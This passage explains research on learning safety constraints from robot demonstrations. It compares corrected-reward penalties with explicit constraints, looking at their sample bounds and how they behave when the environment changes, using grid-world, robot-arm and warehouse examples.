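Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, show what a robot can gain by entering states the expert never visited. In one test, the expert could move in only four directions and crossed a grid along its top and right edges. The robot could also move diagonally and learned to cut through the middle. The expert's route was as short as any that four directions allow, so it does not show whether the middle cells are forbidden. A worst-case learner that assumed the expert could move diagonally would have concluded that something on the shortcut was forbidden.

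In another test, people controlled a robot arm with a joystick that moved it along one axis at a time. A robot that copied them took 100 seconds to finish the task, while one trained with the new method took 12. The method rewards progress towards the goal. When the robot passes through unfamiliar states between two familiar ones, the method estimates the progress of the unfamiliar states from the familiar ones.

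These tests involved no unknown prohibitions, so treating unvisited states as permitted was safe. In the warehouse, the same method could send the robot through the gap even if a rule forbade it. The forklift's trips can't show whether such a rule exists, so the robot has to decide based on its prior and the stakes.

### An explicit constraint or a corrected reward?

A prohibition may also fail to carry over if the learner stores it as a penalty instead of an *explicit constraint*. In the warehouse, a penalty on the short aisle stopped working once the middle aisle closed. The simplified method of Hugessen and colleagues uses a *corrected reward*, which adds such penalties to the known reward to make the demonstrated behaviour the best choice.

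Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how many samples the two approaches need. For S states, A actions, a discount factor γ and an error ε, their upper bounds grow in proportion to

corrected reward: SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

explicit constraint: SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

Ignoring other constants, the explicit constraint's bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is about 11 for γ = 0.7, the value used in the grid experiments, and 100 for γ = 0.9. A larger upper bound doesn't prove that the explicit constraint needs more data, but the corrected-reward approach also learned faster in the experiments.

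Learning an explicit constraint takes extra samples because the learner has to distinguish forbidden actions from irrelevant ones. The constraint needs to forbid only the untaken actions that would have earned more than the expert's choice, so the learner has to estimate which those are. Near-ties are hard to classify, so the sample bound rises as the smallest difference in reward shrinks. A corrected reward doesn't require this distinction, since it only has to make every untaken action no better than the expert's choice.

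### When the goal becomes more valuable

In an example from Yue and colleagues, an expert crosses a small grid and earns 10 at the goal, with a discount factor of γ = 0.7. The direct route crosses a forbidden cell, so the expert goes round it. Where the routes separate, the direct one is worth 4.9 and the detour 2.4. Any penalty above about 2.5 explains the expert's choice, and Yue and colleagues use 3.

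In the new environment, the goal is worth 20 and moves sometimes don't go where the traveller intends. The direct route is worth 6.8 after the penalty and the detour 4.0, so the traveller crosses the forbidden cell. Doubling the reward alone would have led the traveller to cross, because the penalty needed to prevent crossing doubles to about 5. A penalty larger than anything the traveller could earn would work like an explicit constraint, but the demonstrations don't show how large that is.

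The researchers then tested both approaches on four seven-by-seven grids. The goal was worth 1 during learning and between 2 and 15 afterwards, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. The corrected rewards led to violations in the new environments, while the explicit constraints led to safe policies with rewards close to the expert's. In another test on one grid, where only the reward changed, the corrected reward still produced safe behaviour when the goal was worth up to 1.4, but not when it was worth 1.6.

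In a test with a simulated cheetah, increasing the reward by 10% and adding some sensor noise made the corrected reward unsafe. The explicit constraint transferred better, though this test used only three random seeds.

Explicit constraints can fail too if they limit an average cost instead of banning something. Suppose entering a cell has a true cost of 1, the learner estimates 0.85, and the limit is 0.8. Both costs exceed the limit, so the cell is forbidden either way. If a slippery floor then diverts one attempt in ten, the estimated average cost falls to 0.765, which is within the limit, while the true average is 0.9, which is still above it. Yue and colleagues give a similar example with discounting.

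Their experiments also provide little evidence about machines with momentum. A traveller on a grid stops after every move, so the tube is hardly larger than the failure set. An explicit constraint learned from the loaded truck would still be too strict for the light robot.

### Regions that become tempting later

For outright bans, Yue and colleagues prove that an explicit constraint stays effective after a transfer, but only for actions that would have earned more reward than the expert's choice in both the old and new environments. The short aisle qualifies if it remains the best route. The proof doesn't cover an action that becomes attractive only after the change.

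They also prove a bound on how much reward an agent can lose by using a transferred constraint. The bound requires the true constraint to stay the same, and it is tighter when the old and new dynamics are similar and the learned costs are accurate. But the proof assumes that every policy visits every permitted state at least some of the time, so the bound doesn't apply when a policy leaves a permitted region unvisited. One of its constants also shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon grows, which can make the bound very loose.

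If the robot has learned only from trips to the packing table, the explicit constraint or corrected reward it learned may not rule out the long aisle. The robot may therefore take that aisle on its first job at the returns desk, even if the aisle is forbidden.
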